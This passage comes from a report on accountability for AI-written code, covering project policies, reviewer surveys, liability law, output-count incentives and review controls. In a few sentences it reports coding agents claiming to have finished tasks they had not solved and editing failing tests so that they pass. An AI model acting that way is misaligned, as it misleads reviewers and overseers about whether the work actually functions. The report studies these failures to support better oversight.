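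A larger study followed within months. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies from a search of 2,000 repositories and from 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9% forbade it. About two thirds (67.3%) required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code.

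The researchers found an AI policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, so most of these projects apparently rely on custom. Only 43.4% of the policies made the contributor accountable for the result, and the other 56.6% gave no guidance on accountability. Many maintainers may think the point is too obvious to write down.

The wording of project policies varies a good deal. Contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must be able to explain their changes without help from AI. The maintainers of gemini-voyager tell contributors that they needn't fully understand every line the agent wrote. Under the policy for uv, a tool for Python programmers, contributors answer for the code they publish, and the maintainers answer for what they merge and release.

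That split makes sense for volunteers. A project can reject a stranger's code or ban the stranger, but it can't make them return six months later to fix it. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 48.4% were closing pull requests with little or no review and 20.8% were banning users. These measures protect maintainers' time but don't provide anyone to fix code already merged.

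The Linux kernel project follows the submitter rule closely. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* policy, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that accompanies every change. Contributors use this line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally do that. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

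The sign-off is mainly a promise that the contributor has the right to submit the code, so it gives little assurance that the code works. Contributors must also review the code and take responsibility for it, which addresses that gap, but the project cannot directly check whether they have read it. Sasha Levin, a developer who pushed for a written policy, promised to document the agreed position but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

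Kernel contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line. At first they had to name the model. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the name with "LLM" (large language model) because naming models gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. The kernel adopted the change. This fits the rule that the human answers for everything, but it will make it harder to tell whether one model's changes fail more often than another's.

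Projects disagree about disclosure. Some require a line crediting the AI tool in each saved change, while the maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to remove such credits and take full ownership of every line of code. Both approaches aim to make a person responsible, but reviewers need disclosure to know which changes to check more closely. These policies are also new. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, projects created 84 in 2026 and had already revised about half.

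### What reviewers ask for before they read

Individual reviewers also set conditions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 66.5% wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they reviewed it in detail, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of its intent. Fewer looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%) or an explicit statement of ownership (32.2%). Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

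Respondents also rated how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its tests without asking for more explanation.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Refactoring said to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The biggest drop was for refactoring, where the reviewer has to trust a claim that the tests may not cover. AI authorship probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because the question about AI-written changes always came after the one about human-written changes and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

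*Who Pays the Review Cost?* introduces the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a change looks finished but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. In the refund example, the reviewer would have to work out the voucher rule, find someone to confirm it and write the missing test.

Stricter entry conditions could easily shut out beginners, who have no track record. Before reviewing a newcomer's submission that they suspected was low-effort AI work, 55.6% of respondents would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change. A professional response to early feedback strongly influenced 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile strongly influenced only 23.4%. In open answers, respondents tended to consider extra scrutiny fair when evidence or effort was missing, but not when AI authorship was the only reason.

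These are good signs of whether a person will stand behind a change, but some are becoming easy to fake. An agent can write an ownership statement, and it can answer a reviewer's questions if the contributor pastes them in. A short conversation in which the contributor explains the change would be harder to delegate, though it also takes the reviewer's time.

### Where developers keep the final say

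In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and sorted the 1,535 written answers into five levels, from no AI involvement to full automation. Developers kept at least the final approval in 74% of the answers. In another 10%, the AI could decide and proceed unless the developer stopped it, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement.

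Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even when they welcomed its suggestions. A one-standard-deviation increase in felt accountability was associated with 18% lower odds of allowing it. One developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But accountability had no detectable effect on whether developers would let the AI proceed without their approval.

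Demanding tasks had the opposite effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in how mentally demanding developers found a task was associated with 20% higher odds that they let AI make decisions without required approval. That is understandable when people are overloaded, but errors may also be hardest to notice in demanding tasks. If a company assigns responsibility without reducing the workload, the workload could therefore counteract the effect of that responsibility.

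The study can't show that accountability caused these preferences, since Choudhuri and colleagues measured both at the same time. The developers described what they wanted over the next one to three years, and the surveys on approval requests suggest they may be less careful in practice.

### Who pays under the law

Legal liability usually falls on companies. In most legal systems, an employer has to compensate people harmed by an employee's carelessness at work, and a customer who loses money can sue the company that sold the service. Whether that company can recover anything from the agent's vendor depends largely on their contract.

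The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product. As adopted, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. If an agent-written update makes a home heater overheat and damage a customer's kitchen, the customer has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone at the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't escape liability merely by showing that an agent wrote the update or that a reviewer approved it in good faith.

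The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It would not cover the shop's $20,000, which is a purely financial loss, or a business database like the one PocketOS lost. It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such code into a product it sells can still be liable for the product.

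Individual developers can face legal consequences too. Seemann imagines a judge who can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release, and he cites Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case in which individual developers may have to take the blame. That scandal involved deliberate cheating, so it is a poor guide to how courts would treat an honest mistake. A developer who approves an agent's faulty refund code is much more likely to have a difficult meeting with a manager than to end up in court.

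## How output counts reward skipping checks

In that meeting, the developer may also have to account for how much work they have finished. Many companies judge performance by an output count, a measure of volume such as merged pull requests, lines of code or AI tokens used. Time spent reading a draft usually adds nothing to the count. A developer whose pay or standing depends on it therefore has another reason to check less, besides bearing only a small share of the loss when a fault ships.

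### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers might then work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and writing, which the test doesn't measure.

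For a developer, let t₁ be the effort spent producing changes and t₂ the effort spent checking them. The employer sees only a count, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, such as a week of unusually easy tasks. It pays a wage of

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of the count. The developer chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) as large as possible, where C is the personal cost of the effort. Checking appears only in the cost. If the employer wants some of both, its best bonus is

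α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is what a little more production is worth to the firm, and B₂ is what a little more checking is worth. The C terms measure how much more burdensome each kind of work becomes as the developer does more of it or of the other kind. C₁₂ is positive if the two kinds of work compete, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is then the amount of checking the developer drops for each extra unit of production. The numerator is the value of the extra production minus the value of the lost checking. The denominator reduces the bonus if the developer dislikes risk (r) and the count depends on luck (σ²).

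Suppose another hour of production is worth $150 to the firm and another hour of checking is worth $250. If developers drop 0.4 hours of checking for each extra hour of production, the bonus should be at most $50 an hour. If they drop 0.8 hours, the formula gives −$50. Since the firm can't sensibly fine people for finishing work, it should pay no bonus.

In the strictest version of the model, an hour of producing code is as tiring as an hour of checking it, so any bonus for output leads the developer to spend no time checking. If the work is worthless without some checking, the firm does best to pay a fixed salary, even when the developer doesn't mind risk. This result assumes people will do a normal week's work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks, which seems reasonable for most salaried engineers.

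The effect of an output bonus on checking depends largely on whether production and checking compete. A developer who reads a draft closely learns the code and may finish the next change faster. If that effect is strong enough, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus encourages checking too. This is plausible over a year in code the developer works on daily, but a weekly output count does not include time that checking will save months later.

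### A bonus of $50 per pull request

Suppose a pull request takes two hours to produce with an agent and one hour to check, and the developer earns $50 for each one merged. As before, 5% of changes contain a serious fault, a check catches half of these faults, and each escaped defect costs the firm $20,000. Leaving out the time needed for repairs, a 40-hour week looks like this:

| | Checks every change | Checks nothing |
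|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 13.3 | 20 |
| Developer's bonus | $667 | $1,000 |
| Expected escaped defects | 0.33 | 1 |
| Firm's expected loss | $6,667 | $20,000 |

The developer earns $333 more by skipping the checks. The firm gets 6.7 extra pull requests but loses another $13,333, so it gains only if each extra pull request is worth more than $2,050, which covers $2,000 in losses and the $50 bonus.

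A developer who bore more than 2.5% of the losses would be better off checking. If the bonus were $500, that threshold would rise to 25%. Few companies pay by the pull request, but a developer who believes they could lose their job over a low count has far more than $50 at stake.

Paying only for changes that prove fault-free would barely help. The developer would then expect $950 without checks and $650 with them, so skipping them would still earn $300 more. To remove that advantage, the firm would have to deduct $500 for every escaped defect, ten times the bonus. If it traced only one defect in five back to the developer, the deduction would have to be $2,500, and the developer would have a strong reason not to report the other four.

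### Token leaderboards

People judged by an output count might inflate it, check less, or bypass a required review, and evidence of one of these is not evidence of the others. Inflation is well documented, mostly for token counts.

An employee at Meta built "Claudeonomics", an internal leaderboard that tracked AI use by more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the 250 heaviest users. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, relays a report that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 700 million per person. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that plenty of colleagues ran agents that achieved little or nothing, and that top-ranked people were producing throwaway work, which was clear from their prompts. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after the press reported on it.

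Microsoft has had a similar ranking since January 2026. One of its engineers admitted to asking AI questions that the documentation answers faster, having it build prototypes to throw away, and using the agent for jobs that were quicker by hand. The engineer was new to the company and wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", rather than to top the ranking. Salesforce showed staff a minimum expected spend of $170 a month, and some people there looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

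Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of the company's coding agent, and some gave agents pointless tasks to raise their rank. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who had also dealt with the retail outages, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon retired the ranking by early June 2026. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), the company describes KiroRank as a beta project that employees created and it never formally approved.

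Amazon also said it doesn't track AI use as a performance metric and monitors tokens only to understand costs and efficiency. According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), it had told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching anyway. One employee told Tech Newsday that they deliberately climbed the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's statement could still be accurate, since a manager can raise the subject without any formal metric. But people respond to what they think their manager looks at, so an official denial doesn't remove the incentive.

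These few, mostly anonymous accounts don't show how many people inflated their figures, but the companies' reactions make the accounts easier to believe. One reaction was Treadwell's plea. Another was an email, quoted in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), in which Microsoft executive Jay Parikh told staff that the company was not trying to maximise tokens. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, and 57% called this an ineffective way to gauge AI's value.

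Roytburg connects the episode to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. Before anyone published a ranking, heavy token use may have been a fair sign that an engineer was doing something ambitious with agents. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. That may be true of this engineer, but once engineers compete on token use, an agent left running overnight could run up the same bill.

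Needless token use mainly wastes money. The Microsoft engineer discarded the prototypes, so nobody had to review them and no fault in them could reach a customer. A count is more likely to discourage checking if developers can raise it by accepting code.

### Targets for merged code and AI-written code

Several alternatives to token counts have this property. Amazon is now focusing on "normalised deployments", a count of releases, according to LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Scott Wu, who runs Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, wants companies to rank engineers by "how much output they're actually producing". Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* advises managers to look at merged pull requests and hours saved instead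 of tokens. Atlassian, which also sells a coding agent, found that projects using it merged 19% more pull requests than similar projects. The company says rigorous measures of quality are "next on our list".

The number of merged pull requests is a closer measure of useful work than the number of tokens. But a developer can't merge a discarded prototype, so to inflate this count they have to put more code into the product, and the quickest way to do that is to spend less time on each draft.

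Some companies have set explicit output targets. GitLab's *Performance Indicators* sets its development department a target of more than 12 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) per person per month. GitLab also tracks how many bugs people report for each merged request, but has set no target for this because it still has to "consider the right balance between velocity and quality". It does have targets for overdue security problems and outages. The merge target applies to the whole department, so it puts less pressure on any one engineer than a personal quota would.

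In September 2025, AI wrote about 40% of the code at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and chief executive Brian Armstrong had set a target of more than 50% by October, according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase’s daily code is AI-generated* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (2025) that Armstrong had earlier given employees a week to start using AI coding tools and fired those who didn't.

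Of these measures, a target for the share of code written by AI is the most directly connected to automation bias, because a developer who rejects a bad draft and writes the code by hand lowers that share. Coinbase's target rewarded engineers for accepting AI-written code, though neither article shows that they accepted worse drafts because of it.

### Whether counts crowd out checking

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

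Developers don't seem to have increased their pull request counts by splitting work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence that developers weren't gaming the count, but not as proof that the extra code was valuable. Agents can also write more lines than a task needs.

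Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages changed even though the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 before, while the pool of reviewers had grown by only half. Out of those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

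Commented reviews per person stayed level. The multitask model predicts that they would have fallen if the target had drawn individual reviewers away from careful work, so the result looks more like a shortage of reviewing time than a loss of interest in reviewing. But the company could have put more of the time that AI saved into review, and a target for merged pull requests gave it no reason to. The target may therefore have crowded out review more through the company's priorities than through individual reviewers' choices.

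The study can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of better agents arriving. Output rose only about 10% at the announcement, and most of the growth came as developers used AI more. Unreviewed merges also rose among Faros's customers, which presumably include companies without such a target. Isolating the target's effect would require a comparison with a similar company that adopted the same tools but set no target.

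Thinner review did not lead to a visible jump in faults. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but that share can fall without the code becoming safer. If 100 ordinary changes lead to five reverts, adding 100 trivial changes that never fail halves the revert rate. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, but pull requests rose faster. The researchers point out that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

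Developers often blame the pressure to produce. In the study by Newman and colleagues, they said productivity pressure adds to the burden of review and can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, found that they blamed measures that reward quantity and AI workflows that management had imposed. These explanations fit the theory, but they come from people with good reason to resent the extra work, and neither study compared reviews with and without output counts.

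A developer at Meta told Gergely that careless AI code seemed to have caused some serious incidents, almost as if the engineer responsible cared more about producing a lot of code than about quality. This is a colleague's guess about the engineer's motives, so it is very weak evidence.

### Whether people bypass required controls

There is almost no direct evidence that output counts make people bypass required controls. The Meta developer described careless work but no broken rule. Amazon's outage of 5 March followed a change that bypassed the formal approval process, but no published account connects the bypass with an output target. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review spread as company policy, and AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than comparable pull requests by the same author in the same month.

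Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A strong enough reward can evidently lead someone to break a rule, but one teacher's case doesn't show how often engineers do.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Companies can see when an administrator forces through a merge without the required approval, but they have little reason to publish the figures. Developers under pressure also seldom need to break the rule. If a change requires one approval, a colleague can give it with a click. Two developers who both need a higher count can approve each other's work unread, and the records would show full compliance. Pressure to raise output counts is therefore more likely to lead developers to approve changes without reading them than to merge without approval.

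A company could test both possibilities by including the count in performance reviews for only some teams, chosen at random. It would then compare how often each group overrode a required approval and how many known faults its reviewers caught.

### The case for counting AI use

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, was uneasy about Amazon's leaderboard but gave Roytburg the best argument for something like it. He said that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try anything new without an incentive. A developer who tried an early assistant and found it useless may need a push to discover that current agents are much better.

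Results from He and colleagues partly support this argument. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the estimated gain reached about 46% at the level of use they had built up by April 2026. Someone who gave up after a week would have missed most of that gain. The later figure is less certain than the initial one because productive developers also use AI more over time.

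Shopify seems to have tracked token use without causing much trouble. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so people wouldn't compete to top it. He asks the heaviest users what they are spending the money on, which would make pointless use embarrassing. If someone's spending spikes within a day, the system cuts off their access until they confirm they meant it, which has caught runaway agents. This account comes from the executive in charge, so employees might describe it differently.

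The usual reply is that adoption metrics should not be used to judge performance. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by SHRM, a human resources association, distinguishes asking whether people use a tool from counting their tokens per quarter. He compares token counts with IBM's old practice of judging engineers by lines of code, which he says produced bloated software. Ankit Jain, a software founder, told LeadDev that the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management".

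This reply is right, and it also suggests how to keep the useful part. Someone either has or hasn't given an agent a fair trial, and a few real tasks are enough to tell. Token use after that doesn't measure willingness to try. A company could collect the figures for three months and then stop, keeping them from anyone who writes performance reviews. Keeping them from managers matters because Amazon's employees didn't trust its assurance, and Salesforce's experience suggests that people will game even a modest minimum if someone might flag them for missing it.

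### What companies could measure instead

Jain recommends measuring the performance of the whole system rather than of individuals, and pairing every measure of activity with a measure of quality. Each measure of quality can also improve for the wrong reasons.

| Measure | How it can improve without better checking |
|---|---|
| Change failure rate (share of changes that cause a failure in production) | Splitting changes, adding trivial ones, blaming failures on something else |
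| Total incidents or downtime | Reporting fewer incidents, avoiding useful but risky work |
| Rework (share of AI-written code that people later undo or rewrite) | Leaving poor code in place |
| Share of changes with a human review | Approving without reading |
| Review time and comments per change, where lower is better | Approving without reading |

The last row is on Jain's own list because he wants AI to make reviewing easier. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment almost halved, which would have counted as progress by this measure. Jain also suggests measuring the fraction of changes that reach production without a person having to work them out from scratch, but every change that nobody read would count as a success by that measure.

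Total downtime is harder to dilute than a rate, because adding trivial changes doesn't reduce it. Downtime that customers notice is also hard to hide, although it doesn't capture a voucher error that overpays people without anyone noticing.

Another option is to measure checking directly. Auditors from outside the team could thoroughly search a random 5% of changes for faults, chosen after they are merged. Because nobody would know in advance which changes would be audited, the team couldn't be careful with only those. It could still try to influence friendly auditors, and the audits would take time.

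Such audits find too few faults to judge one developer fairly. At the rates in the $50 example, someone who checked everything would have about nine changes audited in a quarter, and someone who checked nothing would have 13. Even if the auditors found every fault, the careful developer would have a clean record 80% of the time and the careless one 52% of the time. For a team of ten, the auditors would find on average about two faults if everyone checked and between six and seven if nobody did, which is enough to tell most such teams apart.

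A team measure also weakens each person's incentive, since a developer in a team of ten gets only a tenth of the credit for careful work. This is less of a drawback than it seems, because the danger in the multitask model comes from rewarding output strongly and care not at all. When both rewards are weak, people are freer to follow their own judgement. Colleagues who share a result may also notice who is approving everything without reading it.

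Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two remedies that don't depend on a better measure. One is to give easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A company could pay some engineers a bonus for output and others a fixed salary to review, though the reviewers would know less about the purpose of each change than the engineers who wrote it. The other is to restrict what people may do, because rules can replace rewards when an employer can't measure care. A software team can refuse to merge or release a change until it meets certain conditions. These conditions will do little to restrain a developer trying to raise an output count if approval without reading the code is enough to meet them.

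## Which controls catch what people miss

A merge requirement is worth having only if it makes a serious fault less likely to get through. The usual controls guard against different failures, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Tested on software developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Reviewers run out of attention partway through | Yes, in one small experiment and in project records |
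| Review matched to risk | Harmless changes use up reviewing time | In use at large companies, but not in a randomised trial |
| Evidence of testing | The reviewer is the first to find out whether the code works | No, only recommended by practitioners |
| Senior sign-off | The reviewer doesn't know the system well enough | Only indirectly |
| Forming a view before seeing the AI's | The AI's answer steers the reviewer | On novices; otherwise borrowed from medicine and aviation |
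| Random audits and planted faults | Nobody knows how much reviewers miss | As a way to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Automated tests and AI reviewers | People overlook faults that software can detect | Yes |
| Gradual release and quick reversal | A fault reaches every user at once | In wide use, but with little measurement |

### Smaller changes

To review code carefully, people should read no more than 200 lines an hour, according to studies cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. At that speed a 1,000-line change takes at least five hours, and few reviewers will spend that long on it. Splitting the change into smaller pieces lets them review each one carefully in the time they have.

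*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 12-file change has about 60% lower odds of a comment than one in a two-file change. The paper also cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it.

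Files were least likely to be involved in a later bug fix when their pull request contained around ten files, and more likely when it was very small or very large. This measure is crude because well over half of the files were involved in some later fix, which may have had nothing to do with the original change.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes a controlled experiment with 28 developers. Splitting a change led reviewers to report fewer false problems but not to find more defects. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

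Splitting can also backfire when agents do it. If an agent divides the refund feature into ten pull requests, one reviewer may approve the new page and another the payment code, each assuming that the other part checks whether the user works for the shop. Ten requests also need ten approvals, and people become less attentive as the number of approvals grows.

### Review matched to risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes skip human review. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A model trained to predict production incidents then scores the change. A language model also reads it and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code. A change that fails any step goes to a person. Changes from AI agents also wait for a set time before merging, so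 that someone can object.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 2% of changes had a serious fault and the score caught the same share of those, 12% of the flagged changes would have one, compared with about 0.9% of the rest. Reviewers who concentrated on the flagged changes would find faults more often, which should help them stay alert, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

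At Meta, RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Teams reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR approves changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems no matter who reviews them. The results show that Meta can recognise low-risk changes, but they don't rule out that human reviewers would have caught more problems in them.

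*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a risk score built at Amazon's Prime Video that detected 83% of risky changes on average across two data sets. The complexity of the code was a much more useful predictor than the number of lines added or deleted, which was noisy. Even a one-line change might remove the check that stops staff from refunding an item twice.

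A risk score gets worse if nobody keeps it up to date. The model behind it learns from recorded incidents, so it can't learn from a voucher error that nobody reported. Teams also face constant pressure to let more changes through. Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and saw no sign of harm, but did not report a statistical test of the difference.

### Evidence of testing

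*Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay on Osmani's website, advises reviewers to refuse changes that arrive without a statement of purpose, the test output and proof that the code has run. This puts the work on the person who requested the change and knows most about it. No study has measured whether this reduces escaped defects, but there is good reason to check an agent's claim that it has finished. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of trials in which a model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of cases.

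The evidence should therefore come from the system that ran the tests, not from the agent's summary. Even a genuine log can mislead if the agent has altered the tests. According to the essay, an agent may change how the program behaves and then edit the failing test so that it passes, so reviewers should read edits to tests more carefully than the code itself.

### Senior sign-off

A senior engineer should be able to notice when a change conflicts with code elsewhere or repeats an old mistake. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. This is a rough measure of how often reviewers use such knowledge, and probably an underestimate, because they may use what they know without naming it.

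There is no good evidence that senior sign-off prevents more faults than ordinary review. Amazon's disputed rule produced no published results. Experience did not predict accuracy in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, but participants judged single functions, where knowing a larger system helps little.

If the senior engineer has five hours a week for 120 pull requests, each gets two and a half minutes, which is enough time to approve a change but not to review it. In the same five hours, they could spend half an hour on each of the ten riskiest. Their sign-off must also be able to block a change. Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action.

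### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a decision before they can accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In code review, a reviewer might have to write down their own concerns before seeing the AI reviewer's comments. Tufano and colleagues suggested this order after finding that developers concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had flagged, but they did not test it.

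In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

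| Help from the AI | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing group were correct less often, at about 67% compared with 72%. The forcing group also rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64.

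*Who Goes First?* (2022) reported a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with 65% of the problems it flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI's diagnosis along with the X-ray. On findings where experts seldom disagree, those who diagnosed first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy hardly differed, and with so few participants these gaps could be due to chance. Cognitive forcing should therefore help most when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, such as the shop's voucher rule.

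The closest test in programming is *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), in which 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses built a course-booking application. One group wrote it by hand, one used AI freely, and one had to explain each piece of AI-written code before adding it, with a second AI judging the explanation. Everyone then had 30 minutes to repair a planted bug without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code and 31% of those who had written it by hand.

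Having to explain the code raised the average building time by about a third, from 48.2 to 64.6 minutes. If it slowed code review by the same proportion, a team could review about a quarter fewer changes in the same hours. At first, 72% of the group found the requirement annoying or an obstacle.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks. The prompt asked participants how the code handled "state updates", and the planted bug broke those updates, so the question may have helped them find the bug later. The experiment also measured whether people could repair code, not whether they rejected faulty drafts.

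Some participants also tried to get past the requirement with little thought. Of the rejected explanations, 62% repeated the prompt or the names in the code without explaining how the code worked. A busy reviewer could do the same, or paste the question into another AI. Developers may also dislike the extra step. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start to one that waited for their questions.

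### Random audits and planted faults

Most teams don't know what share of faults their reviewers catch. They can find out by thoroughly searching a random sample of approved changes for missed faults, or by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers report. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted fault. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to scans of real bags.

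*To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) applies the method to student programmers. The study's code editor offers one-line AI suggestions, a few of which are designed to conflict with what the student is trying to do. Accepting one of these is a sign that the student wasn't reading closely, though some may have planned to correct it afterwards.

Planted faults also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted faults and eight real ones, they are catching about half, so there were probably about 16 real faults and about eight remain. The estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is unlikely if someone has invented obvious mistakes. It is also imprecise, because finding 10 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from 27% to 73%.

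Planting faults might keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare, but nobody has shown that this works in code review. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted faults or resent them, and the team must keep them all out of production. Random audits avoid these problems because they look for real faults, though they find few.

### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Tests can run on every change without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But if a model writes both the code and the tests, the two can share an error. The model may misread the request the same way both times. Its output also depends on the conversation so far, which includes the faulty code by the time it writes the tests. And when it needs an expected result for a test, the easiest source is what the code already does. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model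 that saw code comparing two pieces of text incorrectly, treated the result as intended and wrote a test that required it.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote tests for faulty solutions to programming tasks, either later in the conversation that contained the code or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written in a new one. Both sets ran more than 95% of the lines of code, so line coverage would not have revealed the difference. Models given both the code and the description did barely better than with the code alone.

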